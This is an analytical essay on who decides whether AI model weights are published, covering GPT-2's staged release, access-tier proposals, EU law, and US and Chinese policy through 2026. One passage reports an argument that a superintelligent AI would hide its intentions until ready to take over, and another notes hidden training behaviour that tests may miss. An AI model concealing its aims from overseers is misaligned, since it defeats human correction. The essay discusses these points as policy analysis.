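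During the pauses, four American research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. One of them, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI watched public forums where people had organised hate and disinformation campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no working tools for doing so. It admitted that it couldn't see what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

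Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May. OpenAI said the small increase from August made it more inclined to publish the largest version. But OpenAI had itself released the August version only three months earlier, and the increase from the May version was more than four times as large. Six years later, Wallace and colleagues warned of the same problem, that a series of small increases can add up.

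The detection results were less reassuring. In August OpenAI had said that a useful detector would probably have to be right at least 99.9% of the time. By November its own detector detected about 95% of the largest model's text. If GPT-2 wrote 100 out of 10,000 online comments, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing would catch 95 of the machine's comments and wrongly flag 495 human ones. OpenAI published the model anyway, along with the detector.

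OpenAI had said that a partner's findings or misuse of the August version could change its plans, but it did not specify in advance what result would make it stop the release. Outsiders therefore had no way to say that the model had failed.

Other people were also deciding whether to release their own copies of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had copied the model. Connor Leahy, later a founder of EleutherAI, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release, so the last stage can't have done much to control the risk.

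Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories talk to each other before publishing, because OpenAI had not known whether or how soon others would release something similar. They also wanted developers to vet a research partner once and then share several models with it, because negotiating each agreement had taken so much work.

### The argument over GPT-2

In February OpenAI had withheld the full model without giving a release date, and was heavily criticised for it. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, objected to how OpenAI had made the decision, without saying whether the decision itself was wrong. The company had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics in general, and had published a list of risks without properly assessing them. EFF asked for at least full academic access. It also wanted independent researchers to reach some agreement before anyone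 made such decisions, because it doubted that one organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively.

OpenAI compared its caution to "responsible disclosure", in which a security researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. EFF replied that nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake text. It argued that waiting would not make publication any safer, and that powerful institutions would build their own versions in the meantime.

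Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, set out the case for publishing because he thought nobody had yet made it properly. He estimated that another organisation could train the full GPT-2 model for about $100,000, including mistakes. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many of the people trying to detect and answer the campaign could not. He also valued the few months in which others could prepare, and he did not want sudden releases to become normal. He concluded, "Frankly, I don't know," but was much surer by 2023, when he argued against restricting the sharing of models.

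Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about people faking public support for a cause. Fake comments in an American dispute over internet regulation had been easy to spot because nearly all followed the same format, but GPT-2 could write any number of different ones. He would have given the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for specific research.

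Zelikman agreed with Howard that governments and large companies could build their own copy of GPT-2, and he expected one to appear online within months. But he thought lawmakers could use those months to write rules, while Howard had more faith in a large community developing defences with access to the model. GPT-2's nine-month release did little to show who was right. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the model was fairly harmless, that the delay helped, or that OpenAI couldn't observe the worst actors.

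### A board to advise on research access

In 2022, developers still set their own release policies. EleutherAI and BigScience published their weights, OpenAI offered an API, and Google released only papers about its largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) argued that it was a mistake for each developer to decide independently. They proposed a review board to advise developers on requests from outside researchers.

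A developer would first announce which models it was offering and what research it most wanted to see. A researcher would send a review board two or three pages explaining the project, the type of access it needed and how she would manage the risks. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would review the proposal. They could question her and negotiate a different kind of access. The board would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider community would know if it went against the recommendation.

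Liang and colleagues expected release norms to emerge from many particular decisions, much as judges develop law through cases, and did not try to write a general policy. Their proposed board would need members from universities, industry and civil society who understood both the technology and its social effects. The public would have little reason to trust a board dominated by developers, but developers might ignore one that excluded them.

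The proposal addresses much of EFF's complaint about GPT-2, since academics would have a regular way to request access and developers would find it harder to refuse without a reason. It does much less about companies that want to release their weights to everyone. Liang and colleagues limited the board to research access, so Stability AI could have published Stable Diffusion without consulting it.

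Selecting researchers carefully would not rule out a leak like LLaMA's. Liang and colleagues suggest a safer arrangement, in which researchers work with the weights on computers the developer controls.

### Keeping some models back at first

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends that developers and governments accept that some future models will be too dangerous to release to the general public at first, such as those that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. A developer might still release such a model later, once society had better defences. The paper does not claim that any model available in 2023 was already too risky.

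A developer can't reverse the release of a model's weights, so it should assess an open-weight model more thoroughly than a closed one. It should also let outside testers fine-tune the model before release, because other people will do so afterwards. OpenAI later did much of this with gpt-oss, though it fine-tuned the model itself.

A developer that finds a serious threat should ask why it wanted to publish the weights and whether it can get the same benefits another way. If it hopes that other companies will build products on the model, it can let them write add-ons, which the developer or an outside auditor checks before use. It can give safety researchers deeper API access than ordinary customers get. A few partners may need the weights. The developer can check these partners' backgrounds and put a unique fingerprint in each copy. The fingerprint might help to trace a leak but would not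 make the leaked copy less useful.

All these routes leave the developer in charge of access. If it receives too many applications, it may favour researchers it knows or those whose work suits its business. It also decides which parts of the model researchers can examine, and they may not know enough about the model to ask for the access they need. The paper suggests that an independent body could choose the researchers and set their level of access, which would give that body more power than the Stanford board.

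The recommendation is least helpful in borderline cases. Under it, developers should look for an alternative to publishing if a model poses a significant threat that the benefits of publishing don't outweigh. But honest developers can weigh the threat and benefits differently, and a developer eager to publish will be judging its own model. The paper acknowledges that companies may choose friendly assessors, and it calls for governments to enforce independent assessment when the stakes are high enough.

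### More access in return for evidence of safety

Özcan and colleagues want common standards, so that a model's treatment depends less on which company built it. They describe four levels of access. Anyone could still download most models. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it. Other users could work with it in a sandbox, a protected environment where they could experiment without receiving the weights. If none of these arrangements made a model safe enough, the developer would not release it.

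Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer could present its evidence as a "safety case", a set of precise claims about a model's safety with the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. Until such evidence exists, a powerful model would stay at a more restricted level.

Özcan and colleagues don't say what score or ability would move a model from one level to another, and their own examples suggest that this would be hard to specify. In 2025 the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND both reported on AI and biological weapons, with the National Academies concentrating on specialised biology tools and RAND on general language models. Both concluded that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without human expertise, but RAND treated the danger as much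 more urgent. An institute setting a threshold would have had to decide which report to follow.

They also compare two models from May 2025. Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed and warned that it might give significant help with weapons. DeepSeek released an updated R1 that anyone could download, and it later did better than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure what a model knows about weapons, so the comparison is weaker evidence of a double standard than it looks. But without a shared test, nobody could say whether Anthropic was too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

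The vetted downloads would work like access to UK Biobank, which lets approved scientists use sensitive health data under security rules. Every recipient would have to follow such rules to prevent a leak. Sandboxes avoid this problem but cost money to run. Özcan and colleagues expect developers who believe in openness to help pay for them. They also accept that some models may eventually become too dangerous for any level of access, which would leave most of the world without those models.

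### Permission unless someone shows unacceptable risk

A guest commentary in AI Frontiers in August 2025 puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a model. It argues that developers should be free to publish powerful models unless the risk is unacceptable and cannot be addressed by a less burdensome measure. It also argues that regulators should consider how likely and serious the harm is, and how confident they are in their estimates. The commentary would allow restrictions on technology designed for crime, but would not restrict a general-purpose model because of speculative dangers.

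A developer's safeguards are only one of several defences. Banks can block suspicious payments, social media companies can remove content, and firms that sell synthetic DNA or fertiliser can check their customers. If these defences work, society can tolerate a model that will answer dangerous questions. But if the best models are all closed, workers and small businesses will have to "rent their digital plows" from the companies that own them, which the commentary calls digital feudalism.

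It also claimed that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For hacking, that claim was easier to defend in 2025, before researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working attacks.

Requiring firm evidence of danger before withholding a model is risky because releasing its weights cannot be undone. The best evidence that a model helps people make weapons would be that someone had used it to make one, and by then it would be too late to withhold the model.

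The commentary is more moderate than its title suggests. It would let governments require outside tests before release if necessary. Developers would share the results with the American or British testing institute and record their reasons for publishing. Özcan and colleagues want much the same tests but disagree with the commentary about what should happen when the results are inconclusive.

### Waiting for a first serious incident

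In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI safety campaigners should not try to get open-weight models banned yet, although he expects the models to cause serious harm eventually. He thinks campaigners should instead say "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action".

His reasons are mostly political. People hate to make sacrifices for a disaster that hasn't happened, but they demand action at once after the first one. He argues that campaigners should therefore use their influence to push for preventive rules only if waiting for a warning would be fatal. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking might cost billions of dollars, but he thinks it fails the test because governments would respond long before the internet collapsed.

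Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most people who have tried to use them have been incompetent, and at least half of the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists killed nobody. AI would presumably make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An early attack might kill two people instead of one, and he expects governments would then panic and "ban everything".

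Alexander concedes that biological attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there may be no attempt at all in the short period between slightly helpful models and extremely dangerous ones. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every five years on average, and the period lasts one year. The chance of no warning is then about 82%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent. But even if it doubled them, the chance of no warning would still be 67%. These rates are invented, but they show how much his argument depends on a long interval or a large increase in attempts. He also replies that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to act, which seems more plausible.

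A ban after the first attack would also apply only to later models. It could prevent a catastrophe if the model used in that attack was much weaker than the one a mass killer would need, and if developers in other countries obeyed it too.

Alexander is advising campaigners on how to use limited influence. He gives developers no reason to ignore their own test results. A company with good evidence that its model could cause a disaster can decide to keep the weights private without first persuading the public or a government.

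### What developers do now

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals, but unevenly. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework, though Meta had not promised one there. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, which its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes as a model with 30 billion weights, derived from the larger Muse Spark and available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Judging by Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the platform had software ready to run the model on the day it came out, so at least one outside organisation could prepare to distribute it.

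In the same month that Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent board its role in approving safety criteria, Meta promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). If the board had not yet reviewed that model, it could not have refused the release without making Meta break a public promise.

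In China, Moonshot AI planned to offer Kimi K3 as a hosted model for eleven days before publishing the weights, similar to a shorter version of one stage of the GPT-2 release. Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 was two weeks. Each developer chose the length of its delay. Moonshot published its code but not its training data.

In Europe, Mistral (2025) published Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, and has since replaced it with Large 4. Mistral provides documentation for Large 3 and lists it as a general-purpose AI model, a category that carries duties under European law. The European Open Source AI Index found the model's weights but no training code or information about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the company zero for explaining how it acquires data. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a method for filtering users'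 requests but no tests of dangerous abilities.

Most of the proposed rules depend on evidence of what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are still the clearest example of a developer publishing such evidence.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a company wants to publish a model with 300 billion weights and also has a smaller version with 30 billion. Two groups of outside testers have removed the large model's refusals and examined whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows what the company would probably do under three of the rules, depending on what the testers found.

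| Testers' conclusion | Staged release | Tiers | Permission by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find no serious help | Publishes the small version now and the large one some months later | Publishes both | Publishes both |
| One finds serious help, the other doesn't | The same, unless it sees misuse of the small version | Offers the large version in a sandbox or to vetted researchers | Publishes both and records its reasons |
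| Both find serious help | Stops before the large version | Keeps the large version in a sandbox or doesn't release it | Withholds the large version, if no cheaper measure would reduce the risk enough |

The rules lead to similar decisions about the large model unless the testers disagree. In that case, a small firm that wants to adapt the model can do so immediately under permission by default, has to wait some months under staged release, and may never get the weights under the tiered scheme. If the more worried testers were right, permission by default has made the weapon-making help permanently available online.

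Staged release may not provide much useful evidence here, because the small version could lack the dangerous ability altogether. Months without misuse would then be weak evidence about the large version. The tiered scheme gives the company time to run a third set of tests, and it can still publish if the results are reassuring. That time is less useful if a competitor has already published a similar model.

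The choice of testers could matter as much as the rule. If the company could hire only the less worried group, it could present a disagreement among experts as a clean result and then publish the large model under any of the three rules. Özcan and colleagues' scheme guards against this best, because public institutes would set the tests.

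## How governments and the public have entered the decision

If public institutes set the tests, a developer is no longer the only judge of its own model. The European Union has partly done this by imposing legal duties on the developers of the most powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. The United States relies on voluntary testing, and in August 2026 the White House left open-weight models out of it.

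### What European law asks of open models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. A developer must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

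Developers of open-source models do not need the documentation or the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Act's definition of "open-source" is looser than the Open Source Initiative's because it does not require developers to publish their training code.

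European Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude models from the AI Act's open-source exemptions if their licences require a separate commercial agreement for some uses or set limits by number of users. OpenAI's gpt-oss has an acceptable licence, Apache 2.0. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.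 The Act involves the Commission early because, according to its preamble, a developer may find it harder to comply after publishing the weights.

The threshold covers some well-known open models but not others. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per active weight per token. By that estimate, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. The larger of the two Apertus models, with 70 billion weights and the same number of tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴, which is under it. Meta's newer Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold only if Meta had trained it on at least about 40 trillion tokens. A recent model can therefore be more capable than an older one and still avoid the presumption. The Commission can designate such a model using criteria such as its number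 of users, but it must justify each designation.

Even above the threshold, a developer doesn't need permission to publish. It must run the tests and be ready to show them to the Commission, which can demand changes or order the developer to withdraw or recall a model. A recall order would be hard to carry out once people have downloaded the weights.

The Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the European market before August 2025, including Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The power to fine is so new that its effect on releases is still largely untested.

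Before then, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation. It endorsed a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

### The American finding of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, conducted the study and collected more than 300 public comments. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

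NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to gather evidence on what the models could do and be ready to act if the danger grew. Meta's Llama 3.1 was then a week old, and the best open-weight models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the finding is little help in deciding whether a government should restrict GLM-5.3.

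President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, was more favorable to open models. It argued that these models, which it assumed would be American, could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value" (quoted in Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*).

### Kimi K3 and the idea of a ban

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026. It scored 57 on an index that combines about a dozen benchmarks, three points below the best closed American model at the time and six above GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. Rogin and Frankel report that Chinese models by then handled close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, nearly three times their share in January. That was a very fast change, even for OpenRouter's customers, who are unusually willing to switch models.

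Most officials in Washington thought Chinese open-weight models were a threat but disagreed about the remedy. Some worried about hacking. Others thought that if hospitals, banks and armies built their software on these models, Beijing would gain influence over technical standards and even over the political assumptions in the software. Officials considered stopping American companies from using the models and, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), imposing sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that they did not openly ask for a full ban.

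The case for sanctions rested on American officials' accusations that Chinese laboratories were distilling closed models on a huge scale without permission. In distillation, a laboratory sends another model a very large number of requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This lets it copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to the weights, for much less than it would cost to develop them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

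Distillation has little to do with whether a model is open. A Chinese company could distil Claude and sell the result as a closed service, while an honest developer could publish the weights of a model trained without any other model's outputs. A ban on open weights would therefore block the honest developer's release without affecting the company that distilled Claude.

### The letter of 24 July

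On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the US government not to crack down on open-weight AI. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation among the signatories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted the letter in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views.

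Google and OpenAI had joined the list by 27 July. The next day, eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) put the total at more than 50 companies, and in August Astral Codex Ten counted well over a hundred.

OpenAI's signature was a surprise because on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as jointly opposed to advocates of open models. But OpenAI may not have changed its mind. A company can oppose "premature restrictions", as the letter did, and still want regulators to examine the strongest open models more closely.

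The letter also defended distillation as a common way to improve and check models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with theft. Willison found this the only surprising part of the letter. It makes more sense given who signed, since many smaller developers train on other models' outputs and a broad ban would hurt them.

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake.

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
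|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against early restrictions | Sells the chips that people need to run open models |
| Microsoft | Against early restrictions | Rents out computers on which customers can run any model |
| Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face | Against early restrictions | Publish or host open-weight models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed within three days | Earn most from closed models but also publish smaller open ones |
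| Anthropic | Against a ban, for chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory tests | Sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones |
| Moonshot | Published the model | Can charge large companies that host it |

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reached a similar view in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. The firm found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible but thought that restricting access could favour big AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

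### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American companies from using them would not help with either of his two main fears.

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His second fear is that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that a model will itself behave dangerously. He wrote that open weights could raise this risk, but that the people likely to misuse them are not law-abiding American businesses. Banning American businesses from using Kimi K3 would therefore,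 in his view, mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

He asked for three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should crack down on distillation "operations" of industrial size, which he said could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

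Amodei's argument against a ban is strong, and it goes against his company's interest, since a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The first two measures, which would limit chips and distillation, would serve that interest by slowing the Chinese developers that undercut Anthropic's prices, but this doesn't make his security argument wrong.

The testing proposal would affect the release decision most directly. Amodei wants the tests to show whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He did not say who would run the tests, what result would block a release, or how capable a model must be before testing is required. A government would have to answer these questions before a developer could know whether it may release a model. The tiered schemes that researchers have proposed leave much the same questions unanswered.

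He also conceded that the tests would work only if they were global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China has as much to fear from an epidemic as anyone. But he would be asking the Chinese government to limit its developers while the US government tried to deprive them of chips. Rival governments have cooperated on worse terms, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the tests were another way to hold China back.

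### Testing that leaves out open models

Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models. The government can ask for access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

On 4 August, White House officials explained the testing framework to AI companies in a private meeting. The framework would cover only closed American models with leading cyber abilities. People familiar with the meeting told reporters that the framework excluded both American and Chinese open-weight models. Xinhua also reported that an open-weight model might face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

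Outsiders cannot check these accounts against the framework's text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the framework in August but had not published it. The clearest statement on the record came from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also said a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

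Oddly, the exemption means the government doesn't ask to see open-weight models before release, even though nobody can withdraw them afterward. It does test closed models first, which a company can still fix or withdraw once they are out. There are practical reasons for this. A Chinese company has little incentive to give American security officials an unreleased model, and burdening only American open developers would help their Chinese competitors. Open models have also usually been weaker than closed ones, though GLM-5.3 shows that this is a poor guide to their hacking ability.

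The government can still test an open-weight model once it is available. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and its British counterpart examined the hosted version of Kimi K3. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, called Z.ai's latest model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. Defenders can learn from such tests what to prepare for, but the results can inform the decision to publish only if the tests happen beforehand and the developer is willing to listen.

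It is unclear how much the public will learn from such tests. The Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials asked CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they put Trump's order into effect. The joint work on Kimi K3 shows that the halt was not complete. But if security agencies take over the testing, researchers who want to challenge a result may not be able to see it.

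### Congress turns to Chinese models

Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August. Its formal purpose is to support the use of American open AI models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, but the full committee, the House and the Senate still had to act.

According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department find out what stops people from adopting American open models and help remove those obstacles. The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, security flaws, weak safeguards and the ability to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and publish the results alongside comparisons with American models. The bill would not restrict anyone's release.

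These public assessments could help a hospital or bank choose a model. They would be more useful if the department examined American open models for the same dangers, since a Meta model that helped someone make a weapon would be as dangerous as a foreign one that did. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times accused the bill of double standards in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The objection is fair, although the newspaper has its own government's policy to defend.

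A second bill comes closer to European law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would make companies that train the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act's supporters hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. The wider package it came from would also suspend, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI, so a weak federal act could leave less oversight than before.

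On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX now owns, had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and told the committees it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

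The chairmen's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The chairmen also propose a national initiative to build American open-weight models with public computing power, because they found that no American model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

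The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security Committee thinks models will be harder to remove, since people rename them and build them into other products.

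The comparison is only partly convincing. Downloaded weights keep working whatever Beijing does, so their users depend on a Chinese supplier for better models later but not for parts or repairs. The committee argues more convincingly that a model may carry behaviour from its training that ordinary tests don't reveal, and that a company may not know which model is inside a product it buys.

The committee also cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an AI hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring American agencies from using DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker. Amodei's objection applies here too, as it does to most of the chairmen's recommendations on the use of Chinese models.

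Whether Congress acts on any of this depends on the Democrats, who won both houses in November and will take control in January. They have promised many investigations of technology companies. Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, has said the United States should compete in open models rather than retreat from them. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins will have to start again.

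### What China wants from open weights

China's leaders have publicly encouraged open release. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 appeared, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", as quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee.

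The committee regards this as a plan to make other countries dependent. It cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and an ecosystem that customers find hard to leave. It also argues that state investment funds and subsidised computing let Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish their models. A little-known developer can win users abroad more easily with a free model than with a paid service, and it can later charge the largest users, as Moonshot's licence allows.

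Beijing's support may have limits. Nine days before Xi's speech, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. The officials had also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. Their reasons were national security and control over leading technology, and American models such as Mythos had added to their concern.

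Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows that the talks had not stopped open releases by the end of July. If Beijing imposes such limits, it will take the release decision away from the companies that publish most of the strongest open-weight models. One government would then be deciding in private about technology that much of the world uses, though people who fear those models might welcome the result.

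### What the public has been asked

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that month in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The result doesn't show what voters think about open release. A voter who dislikes a data centre near her home, one who fears for his job and one who wants more American open models could all have given the same answer. The poll also covered only people who voted, in one country.

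A poll on open weights would need very careful wording. Pollsters could ask whether companies should be free to share AI models that anyone can download and improve, or whether a company should be allowed to publish a model that nobody can recall if it proves dangerous. Both questions describe the same act, but people who had never heard of weights would probably answer them very differently. Most people would need an explanation before answering, and perhaps a chance to hear both sides.

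In citizens' assemblies and similar exercises, organisers choose a group of ordinary people, usually by lot or to match the population, give them information and ask for their views. AI companies and governments have tried several versions.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | What happened to their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | Advice to Meta |
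| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which rules a chatbot should follow | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules |
| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 residents of Belgium chosen by lot | What Europe should want from AI | Recommendations to politicians |

Participants in Anthropic's trial had the most direct effect. They proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals online. Staff merged the popular ones into a list, and the company trained a model to follow it. About half the ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic had already written for Claude. But the company chose the question, edited the answers and decided what to do with the resulting model.

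None of these exercises let participants decide whether a company should release a model. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models when it held its forum and could have asked about that, but it asked about chatbots instead. Participants were helping to design a product that the company had already decided to offer.

A company could give the public a real say over a release by showing the results of outside tests to a panel of, say, 100 randomly chosen people, letting them question experts who disagree, and promising in advance to follow their verdict. Recruiting and briefing the panel would take weeks, longer than the eleven days Moonshot planned between releasing the hosted version of Kimi K3 and releasing its weights. A panel could avoid this problem by setting limits ahead of time, for example on how much help with biological weapons a published model may give, and leaving specialists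 to check each model against them.

### A developer in another country

The most serious objection to moving the decision to national institutions is that neither a panel in Belgium nor a vote in Congress can stop a Chinese developer like Moonshot from releasing its models. A country that restrains its own developers may lose the benefits of their models and still face the risks of foreign ones.

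Governments can influence foreign developers indirectly, but most measures adopted or proposed by late 2026 would not prevent a Chinese company from publishing model weights.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a Chinese developer that wants to publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | In force, with fines possible since August | Must test and report if it offers the model in Europe, and risks a fine |
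| White House testing before release | Voluntary | None |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed by a House subcommittee | American officials would publish an assessment of its model |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems | In place for DeepSeek at civilian agencies, recommended for the rest | Loses some customers |
| American chip controls | In force, with a new rule in November against remote use of chips | Has less computing power to train the next model |
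| Chinese limits on foreign access | Under discussion in July | Could forbid the release |

The EU's rules have the widest reach on paper because they cover any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever the developer is based. A company that sells services to Europeans has a reason to comply, but one with no European business can ignore a fine. The Commission would then have to turn to hosting platforms to make the model harder to find.

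A developer can also try to avoid the rules by excluding Europeans from its licence. Meta's terms for Llama 4 did not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the EU. This kept European firms that followed the terms from using the models, but it did not protect Europeans from someone elsewhere who might use a copy to harm them.

Chip controls take effect earlier than the other American measures, since a company can't publish a model it couldn't train. But they slow developers that test their models carefully as much as those that don't, and they have no effect on weights that are already published.

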